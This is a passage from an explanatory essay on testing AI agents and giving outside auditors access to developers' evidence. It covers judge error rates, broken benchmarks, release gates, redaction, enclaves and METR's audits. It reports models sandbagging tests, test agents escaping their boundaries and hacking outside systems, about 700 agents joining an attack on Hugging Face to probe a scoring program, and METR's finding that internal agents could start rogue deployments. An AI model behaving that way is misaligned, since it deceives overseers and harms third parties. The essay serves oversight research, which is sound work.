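The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges. To estimate the judge's error rates, the team first needs people to label some runs, and it is usually hard to find enough bad ones. If experts label 100 runs and only 14 are bad, the estimate of specificity depends on those 14. A judge with an estimated specificity of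 0.60 could easily have a true specificity of 0.40 or 0.80, and the true pass rate could then be anywhere from 79% to 90%.

The correction becomes less reliable as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a very small number and magnifies any error in the estimates. The paper also warns against using one set of labelled runs for two versions of an agent. Suppose the shop's new version is no better than the old one but writes more convincing replies when it is wrong, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. With the old estimates, the shop would calculate a true rate of 91% for the new version and 86% for the old, and the five-point improvement would be due entirely to the judge's lower specificity.

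Correcting the average also doesn't help a gate that acts on single verdicts. The same judge wrongly fails 2% of good runs, so if it grades 40 scenarios and all must pass, a perfect agent clears the gate only 45% of the time.

Judges in real use can do much worse than in this example. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on a working business agent with labels that people reviewed independently. The judge marked only 54% of completed tasks as complete, and the other reported rates imply a specificity of about 87%. It would have put the agent's success rate at 27% when the true rate was 33%.

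Human reviewers working alone got 68% of verdicts right, compared with 76% for the judge. Reviewers who worked with the judge got 82% right. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that replacing the judge with a person wouldn't necessarily make a gate more accurate.

Wattamwar and colleagues want ECP's runtime to reject any judge without a recent record of how well it agrees with people. They also list biases, such as a preference for longer answers, with percentages from Digital Applied, which warns that the figures come from 2024 research on much older models. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but the percentages are not current error rates.

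### When the test is wrong

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can give wrong results if the test is bad. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

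Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and so failed good work. Others checked too little and passed incomplete work. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1%.

The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks, or about 587 passes. Even using the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. The audit may also have missed some faults, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

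A firm's own tests are not necessarily this bad, because OpenAI was looking at tests that programmers had written for another purpose. But the same faults appear in small test sets too. When a check is too strict, like the one for "$18" in the refund example, the build gate blocks a good version and somebody soon complains. A test that checks too little is harder to notice, because it passes every time and looks like a success.

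Grading faults can also make an agent look much less capable than it is. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. One grader had rejected the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the agent a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task no good model ever passes is probably broken.

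A less obvious fault is grading a run before its effects are complete. The refund agent may stop as soon as the payment system accepts its request, and the system may reject the payment a minute later. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, tested this with fixed tool calls and a change to a stored value that took effect up to a quarter of a second late. All 150 delayed changes counted as failures when they graded at the moment the agent stopped, and as successes when they waited.

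The experiment also had pairs of runs share the same stored data. The delayed change from the first run spoiled the second run's result in all 150 pairs with a delay. Keeping the data separate removed the effect. The experiment was built to produce these problems, so it shows how they arise but not how common they are.

If one run can affect another, the runs are not independent, and both pass^k and the calculations for the 40-scenario gate are misleading. Earlier runs can also inflate the agent's score. Anthropic saw Claude do better on some internal tests because it had looked through files left by earlier attempts.

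Casheekar and Tangirala then read the public documents of ten well-known agent tests. Six did not explain what happens to operations that are still running when the agent stops, and only three gave clear evidence for counting each run separately. One person classified the documents, the ten tests were not a random sample, and some may have safeguards that their documents don't mention. Still, a firm that copies one of these designs for its own gate can't assume that the design deals with the problem.

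### Tuning the agent to the gate

When a gate blocks a version, engineers naturally read the failed scenarios and change the prompt until those scenarios pass. Wattamwar and colleagues call this test contamination. In the refund example, an engineer might add a line telling the agent to look up the order whenever a customer mentions a broken mug. The test would then pass, but the agent would still accept claims about other items, such as a broken lamp, without looking up the order.

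This can happen without any such shortcut. Suppose an engineer tries ten edits on the agent that passes each scenario 85% of the time, and none of them makes a difference. There is about a 95% chance that at least one will clear the four-failure gate. If one does, the engineer will keep it and believe that it worked.

Firms usually divide the tests into two sets. Engineers can read and fix failures in the first set, which then shows whether old faults have come back. They don't see the second, held-out set, which the firm runs rarely, perhaps only before a release. Its pass rate is the better estimate of how well the agent will handle new customers. That estimate gets less reliable each time the firm runs the set, because engineers can use even a bare pass or fail to decide which version to keep. The firm therefore has to replace the held-out tests from time to time.

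ECP's planned sealed manifests would enforce part of this, but they would not stop a team from trying ten versions and keeping one that passed by luck, unless the runtime also limited or recorded the number of attempts. Sealing would also make it harder for developers to find faults in a test. OpenAI's reviewers found the faults in SWE-bench Pro by reading the tasks, the tests and the agents' attempts. If developers can't read a test, someone else must check it.

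Tests can also leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may remember the answer. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, partly for this reason, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead and withdrew that recommendation after its July audit. A firm's private tests are less exposed to this, as long as it doesn't publish them. (An agent may also work out that it is being tested and exploit the test, which is a separate problem.)

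### How firms test releases in practice

Few studies look at how firms decide whether a new version of an agent is good enough, and none of the three described here counts how often a gate was wrong. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 detailed case studies with a survey of deployed agents. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that gave different versions to different users. These teams can't run a gate like the one above, which requires a fixed set of tasks.

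Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the results, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules, with many using more than one method. All the case-study teams with an LLM judge also had people review some of its verdicts, often because no quick automatic check existed. Tests can quickly check a programming agent's code, but a mistake by an AI agent working in insurance may only appear much later, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's care.

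*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. Seventeen had low confidence that model updates improved their products, seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and in 19 the developers did the testing as a side task. The sample is small, and the paper uses the results to argue for its own benchmark. But the low confidence fits the case studies, since a team without a fixed set of tests has little to compare an update with.

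In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. They found that tests mostly check basic functions and rarely cover hostile inputs, the limits of what the agent may do, or failures that develop over several tool calls. In 152 of the projects, the agent could do similar things by more than one route, such as changing a file directly or through a command. A test that covers only one route can pass while another is unguarded. The study looked at code and documents, so its findings don't show how the agents behave in use.

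Extensive testing doesn't prevent such gaps either. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would discard old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the agent forgetful. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took 15 days after the release to fix the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. After these incidents Anthropic promised wider tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and slower rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

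### What a gate can decide alone

A gate can safely stop a version without human review when a coded check finds that the agent broke a clear rule. If the check is wrong, the firm loses an hour or two. An LLM judge's verdict is better used to call in a person, as in EIO-Agents.

Letting a version through is riskier than blocking it, and the risk depends mostly on whether the firm can undo the damage. A gate that uses repeated runs and a comparison with the old version can reasonably approve a small change to an agent that drafts replies for staff to check, because the firm can go back to the old version if quality falls slightly. The same gate shouldn't approve a new model for an agent that pays out money, because some of the losses will be permanent and 200 clean runs can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

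Other decisions involve no failed test. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. No pass mark could have settled whether the trade was good, because that depended on what users wanted.

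Saying that a version "passed its gate" tells an outsider little without how many runs were used, how many failures were allowed and how many attempts it took. The refund agent that fails 15% of the time can pass by luck on its first attempt or only on its third, and the claim would be true in both cases.

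## The case for letting the developer choose what outsiders see

An outsider checking a claim such as "this version passed its gate" needs evidence that only the developer has, and the developer must decide how much to share. Large developers mostly hold that an outsider's access should match the claim under review. They share prepared evidence by default and raw records only in exceptional cases.

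### Access matched to the claim

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how Forum members apply this rule. Reviewing a test's design takes only documents, unlike repeating the test. A biologist can judge from the questions and scoring rules whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer of the developer's whole safety argument needs its claims, the results behind them and the assumptions connecting the two. Testing a model's underlying abilities may require a version with little safety training. In all these cases, the Forum wants developers to protect their training data and their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

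Documents can be enough for a useful review. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing it, OpenAI wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the computers or expertise for such training, so OpenAI did the training itself and spent several weeks sharing its method and results with outside reviewers. It changed the procedure on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This is the company's own account, but readers can check the published list.

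The best argument for starting with limited access is that leaks are permanent. The developer can give an auditor more access later if she has too little, but nobody can recall a copied file. Each additional person, laptop and login also adds a way for the file to leak.

Prepared evidence can also be easier to use than raw material. According to Mother Jones, the Hugging Face investigators needed AI agents to get through their raw material, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

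Developers might also refuse to take part if auditors demanded too much, since most outside audits are voluntary. This is why Wattamwar and colleagues rule out any future version of ECP that requires raw reasoning. Their argument is convincing for a test report, which could reach any customer or competitor, but less so for a chosen auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has already let several outside organisations read its models' chains of thought, because some behaviour may be visible only there, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

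If a developer's rule is to match outsiders' access to the claim being checked, it may have to hand over the model's raw reasoning to support a claim such as "this model doesn't sandbag". Always insisting on curated evidence would break that rule.

### What disclosure can damage

The most serious loss would be the weights, because whoever has them can run the model out of the developer's sight and retrain it for harmful uses. The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals launched in 2023, claimed to have trained GPT-J, a freely available model, on data about malicious software. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

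The closest case they give to a leak through auditors is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta sent it to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files. The complete model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

A company's methods can leak as well. Someone who learns how a developer prepares its data and trains its models can build a similar model without copying any weights. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its models. AI companies also fear losing secrets through evaluators who work in their offices and might later join a rival, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

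Attackers can also steal an honest auditor's login. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records at the software firm Salesforce. They used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records and search them for more passwords and keys. An auditor's account at an AI company would be a similar target.

A competitor can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Raw reasoning is better training material than bare answers because it includes the steps that lead to each answer. In January 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. The alleged route was OpenAI's ordinary customer interface, and Hurel and colleagues cite no case in which the material came from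 an auditor. The danger depends on how many reasoning traces an auditor can take away and in what form. An auditor could train a model on 100,000 downloaded traces, but not on traces read on a locked computer.

Tests lose their value when their answers leak. If an auditor publishes a developer's tasks and answers, they may end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Auditors who run private tests on a developer's computers face the same risk, because the developer could keep the questions and train on them. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't store what they send.

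Agent logs can expose customers, because a trace contains whatever the agent read. A trace from the bank's agent might include a customer's name, account number and recent purchases. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that complete audit records can conflict with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. The paper doesn't cite a case in which logs leaked through an audit. The nearest examples, such as the Drift theft, involve other routes.

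Some evidence is dangerous in itself. If a model gives working instructions during a test on biological weapons, the trace contains them. A report on a model's safeguards may list ways to get past them. OpenAI has also given biology and cybersecurity testers versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and a criminal with a stolen login could use those versions too. The harm a leak would do to the public is a strong reason to keep details out of a published report, but a weaker reason to keep them from a vetted specialist, who may understand the hazard better than the developer's staff do.

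### How much each kind of access helps an attacker

Hurel and colleagues compare these dangers in a matrix of eight kinds of access and eight security risks. They developed it in three workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists in late 2025, and consulted 39 experts in all. The table below shows part of the matrix. A dash means they gave no rating.

| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
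|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send questions and read the output, sometimes with the chain of thought | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals, including its weights | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Low | High |
| See test data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| See settings, such as the model's standing instructions | – | – | Medium | Medium |

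A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the attacks are still hypothetical.

Google supported the study and would benefit from rules that let developers restrict access. But Hurel and colleagues argue for protections that fit each kind of access, not for secrecy, and they warn that restricted access can prevent evaluators from finding risks.

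The matrix puts final answers and raw chains of thought in the same row, so a reader can't tell how much the risk of theft increases when an auditor also sees the reasoning. Still, Hurel and colleagues count this row among the two with the lowest overall risk. Letting an auditor read the reasoning is therefore much less dangerous than handing over a copy of the weights.

Stolen logins and accounts that stay open after an audit ends aren't in the table above, but they make nearly all the other risks worse. Hurel and colleagues therefore want developers to control logins and close old accounts in every type of audit. Neither measure requires the developer to withhold evidence.

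### When an outside test gets out of hand

A test can also do harm without leaking anything. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the tests. Cyber tests sometimes use special set-ups with lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the set-ups and controls, combined with the growing abilities of its recent models.

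Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. One of its unreleased models got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on US Rep. Lieu's website.

OpenAI responded by tightening its rules for high-risk outside tests. Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents* lists six things that the company is revising:

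- the scope of a test
- its isolation from other systems
- the credentials within the agent's reach
- monitoring
- the conditions for stopping a test
- the procedure for raising the alarm

Under rules like these, a tester might have to remove all working passwords from the test environment and stop the run as soon as the agent contacts a computer that is not on an agreed list.

The incidents are a good reason for developers to set conditions on dangerous tests, since a careless tester can harm people who never agreed to take part. But all six changes concern how a test runs, and an auditor who reads a finished trace can't set off a new attack, so the incidents are a poor reason to withhold records. Having developers run the tests doesn't guarantee safety either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at OpenAI.

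### What a selection can leave out

The obvious objection to letting the developer choose what outsiders see is that the developer wants the audit to go well. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists "selective use of supportive data while dismissing contradictory findings" among the common flaws reviewers identify in safety arguments. A reviewer can detect this flaw only if she sees the contradictory findings or learns that they exist.

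Suppose the firm behind the bank's agent has 1,000 traces of disputed payments, and in 20 of them the agent left out the legally required notice. The firm shows an auditor 50 traces. If the firm picks them, she may see no failures, even though every trace she gets is genuine. If she picks them at random, she has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 100 random traces, the chance is 88%.

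An auditor who reads 50 traces learns about as much private information whether the firm or the auditor picks them. Privacy and secrecy can therefore justify limiting the number of traces, but they rarely justify letting the firm choose which ones. If a few traces are too sensitive to show anyone, the firm can withhold them and give a reason, and the auditor can report how many the firm withheld.

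Developers can also leave evidence out by accident, because the staff who select it often share the assumptions of the colleagues who designed the tests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find such blind spots. OpenAI had pre-approved the employees that some of its assessors could talk to. It answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

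Broad grounds for refusal make omissions hard to challenge. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research lets the company withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones. Those grounds cover most of the harms described above, but they could also cover almost anything else inside an AI company. A refusal would be easier to judge if the developer had to name the specific harm and explain why no safer form of access would prevent it.

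### Ways to show more and expose less

Many of the harms have technical remedies. Hurel and colleagues list protections against seven of the eight risks in their matrix (all except tampering with the model) and assign the developer responsibility for every technical protection. A company that considers access too risky can therefore often make it safer.

**Redaction** removes or replaces the sensitive parts of a record. The firm that developed the bank's agent could black out names and account numbers before an auditor sees the traces.

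Redaction can also remove evidence that an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "a refund over $100 needs a manager's approval". They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant step, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent complied, even if the record includes thousands of other events. If the firm blacks out the approvals, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the refund rule.

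Replacing identifying details with codes often works better than deleting them. If the firm gives each account its own code and uses it throughout the records, the auditor can still see whether a refund went back to the account that paid. But the auditor has to trust that the firm assigned the codes correctly and removed nothing else. Someone might also recognise a customer from the pattern of their purchases.

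A developer can instead let the auditor see everything and redact only her published report. She can then base her conclusions on the full record, while the public has to trust her. It helps if she can say what effect the redactions have. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows it to do so.

Tiered access gives outsiders more access only when the claim they are checking requires it. Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale from earlier research. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model, read its replies and see basic documentation. The middle level adds partial access to the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may include raw chains of thought. At the highest level, evaluators can examine the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer built the model.

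Tiers limit the number of people with dangerous access. But at present the developer usually decides which level a claim needs, and an auditor at a low level of access may not know what she would have found one level up. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what this means.

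**An on-site reading room** lets auditors study sensitive material without taking it away. The Straits Times describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to review the company's agent-monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

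This prevents bulk copying, and an auditor can still follow up on something unexpected. But she can also remember what she read, so developers rely on confidentiality agreements as well. OpenAI has published a sample clause in which the duty of secrecy lasts two years, or longer for trade secrets.

The auditor has to trust that the files on the developer's machines are real and complete. On a company device, she may also have to assume that the developer can see her searches. Outsiders see even less. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring review, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose those redactions on their own.

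A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't normally read it. It can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running. A developer could load its weights into an enclave, and an auditor could load her tests. The program would then run the tests and release only the scores, without either side seeing the other's material. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights.

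Both sides still have to trust the company that made the processor. They also have to inspect the program, because a malicious one could leak the weights a little at a time in its results. Attackers can sometimes work out secrets from a processor's timing or power use. The signed statement doesn't show that the weights belong to the model customers use, so a developer could load a better-behaved model. Enclaves are best for tests that the auditor has planned in advance. They are little help to an investigator who wants to read the staff's messages or find out why they dropped a test.

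A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that it hasn't changed a file, without showing the file now. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. When the developer later shows someone the file, that person can recompute the fingerprint and compare. The firm behind the bank's agent could publish fingerprints of all 1,000 traces before the auditor picks her 50. If it then replaced a bad trace with a good one, the new trace wouldn't match the published fingerprint. The 950 traces she didn't pick would stay private.

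Wattamwar and colleagues plan to use commitments in ECP's sealed manifests to hide test answers from developers. Short answers are difficult to hide this way. If the answer is "$18", a developer can compute the fingerprint of every amount up to $1,000 and find the match almost instantly. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the answer before computing the fingerprint. But the test program needs that number to check the agent's reply. A developer who runs the program on its own machine could read the number and guess again, so someone else would have to run the check, or an enclave would have to hide the number.

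A commitment also can't show that a record was true or complete. If the firm deleted its worst traces before it published the fingerprints, the auditor would see nothing wrong. The firm could reduce this risk by computing a fingerprint for each trace as soon as a run ends and linking it to the previous fingerprint. Changing an old trace later would then break the chain, but a run that the system never recorded would still leave no sign.

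Nian and colleagues consider redaction, selective recording, restricted disclosure and commitments plausible ways to reconcile full records with privacy law, but they acknowledge that they have not established which privacy methods keep a record good enough for an audit. Researchers could test this by planting known violations in a set of traces, applying a different privacy method to each copy of the set and counting how many violations auditors still find in each copy. Without such results, a developer who shares a redacted record can't assume that an auditor would reach the same verdict from the full one.

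## The case for giving vetted auditors deep access

An auditor who reads the full record doesn't have to guess what a redacted copy leaves out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public needs such auditors. AI companies can't publish everything, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Their own summaries aren't enough either, because companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". A trusted outsider therefore has to read the originals and publish conclusions, much as a financial auditor reads a firm's private records and reports whether its accounts are sound.

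Suppose an AI company claims that it monitors every agent its staff use. Publishing exactly what the monitor looks for could help an attacker. A summary might leave out a team whose agents nobody monitors, perhaps because the people writing it didn't know about that team. An auditor with access to the company's systems could count the agents herself, compare them with the monitoring records and report that the monitor covers, say, 97% of them, without revealing how it works.

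This kind of audit goes well beyond testing a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm inside the company even if the public never uses it. They want auditors to be able to interview staff and see training processes, decision records and the use of computing power, as far as each audit requires. Mother Jones reports that METR went further in October and proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions.

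*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, which is a good reason to compare the paper's argument with what auditors have found when companies gave them access.

### What an auditor could claim at each level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. The last column of the table applies the levels to the invented monitoring claim.

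| Level | How the auditor works | Feasible now? | What she could claim about the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems | Yes, this is the best current practice | "The monitor worked on the system I tested, if the company described its set-up correctly." |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | "Internal records and interviews support the company's claim that it monitors the agents of every team." |
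| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet | "I checked the monitoring in every relevant part of the company, and little of my conclusion depends on the company's word." |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception serious enough to change the findings | Not yet | "The company isn't hiding a significant number of unmonitored agents from me." |

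The claim at AAL-4 is much harder to support than the one before it, though it sounds only slightly stronger. The auditor would have to know that the company isn't running unrecorded agents on other computers. Reading more records can't settle this, because the company produces them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early trials for the top two levels.

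Even a well-supported finding can go out of date within days or weeks, as the company changes a model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. For example, the 97% figure might hold only as long as the company uses the same monitor and no new team starts using agents. Auditors could regularly review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automatic checks would monitor for changes between reviews.

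### How limited access misleads evaluators

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with the narrower job of finding out whether a model can do dangerous things. They look separately at what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it and how long she has. They then define three access levels, which resemble the three tiers that Hurel and colleagues use, and suggest when each might be enough:

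- AL1 (questions and replies, with very little other information) might do for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 (a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information) might suit a model that is clearly more capable than the last one.
- AL3 (full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information) might suit a very large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on her results.

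An access level differs from an assurance level. An evaluator with AL3 access may know one model very well without knowing whether the company's staff monitor it. Charnock and colleagues believe, from their own reading of the EU's code of practice, that their access levels match three of its terms: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

Limited access can make an evaluator miss a danger. A filter may stop a released model from answering a question that it could otherwise answer. An evaluator who can't switch off the filter may wrongly conclude that the model is unable to answer, and a criminal may later find a way around the filter. Reading the model's chain of thought can help the evaluator tell a refusal from an inability to answer.

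An auditor may also have too few attempts to see a rare answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. If the developer limits her to 200 questions, she has only a 2% chance of seeing it. With AL2 access, she could calculate how likely the answer is by writing it out herself and multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. The method covers only the wordings she thinks of, so it complements ordinary questioning.

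Limited access also produces false alarms. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 10% of tries, and the evaluator has time for only five tries. She has about a 1 in 12 chance of seeing two or more successes, which would lead her to estimate a success rate of at least 40%. With another week, she could run the test 100 times, check whether her grader had accepted incomplete answers, and ask whether the developer's own tests gave similar results. Evaluators often don't have that extra time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

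Charnock and colleagues classify methods but don't measure how often evaluators at each level reach a wrong conclusion. They cite research in which testers who could see a model's internal state got more robust results than questions alone would give, which supports deeper access to models. But the evidence on whether auditors should also read a company's internal documents and interview its staff comes from a few real cases.

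### One month at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Outsiders can't study this by testing public products, because the companies' staff use models that nobody else has. The companies gave METR access to those models, along with information about how they were used and how fast they were improving.

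METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security measures. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. METR did not report that any rogue deployment had taken place.

METR also used tests of public models, published documents and findings from a separate exercise in which testers probed Anthropic's supervision of its agents, so readers can't tell how much of the conclusion depends on the secret evidence. Still, METR would have had to guess how the companies supervised their agents from public sources alone.

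The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions in the published text, but METR decided which ones were important, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. As a result, the report gives the public some information about the industry but gives a customer little help in choosing between Anthropic and Google.

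### Six days at OpenAI

The August inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was much shorter and began with a specific event. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on site for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

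The last finding supports the case for deep access. A list of the computers the agents broke into would look much the same whatever their motive, so the investigators also had to study the agents' messages and reasoning. The motive matters for preventing another attack, because if the agents wanted to understand the scoring, hiding the answers more carefully might not have stopped them.

The three investigators also had far too little time to read the material themselves. If they had split the material and each read for eight hours a day for all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They relied on AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. The count of agents is probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, because a program can count senders without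 interpreting what they meant.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much deeper access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, models could acquire dangerous abilities suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements of training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and documents about research that agents had done by themselves. They also held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's list of what it had access to, notes that the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also held back data that it considered too sensitive.

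Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

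The result also depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does.

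Some of METR's findings clearly required access. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration. Without the company's records, an outsider could only have estimated that growth. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, but it stressed the uncertainty and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

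Inside information can also be misleading. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. If Anthropic had chosen this number for a summary, readers would have had no good way to judge it.

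METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up was not very different from what Anthropic had already published. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's figure is consistent with that. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. Here deep access raised the estimate moderately and gave an outsider's view of the causes.

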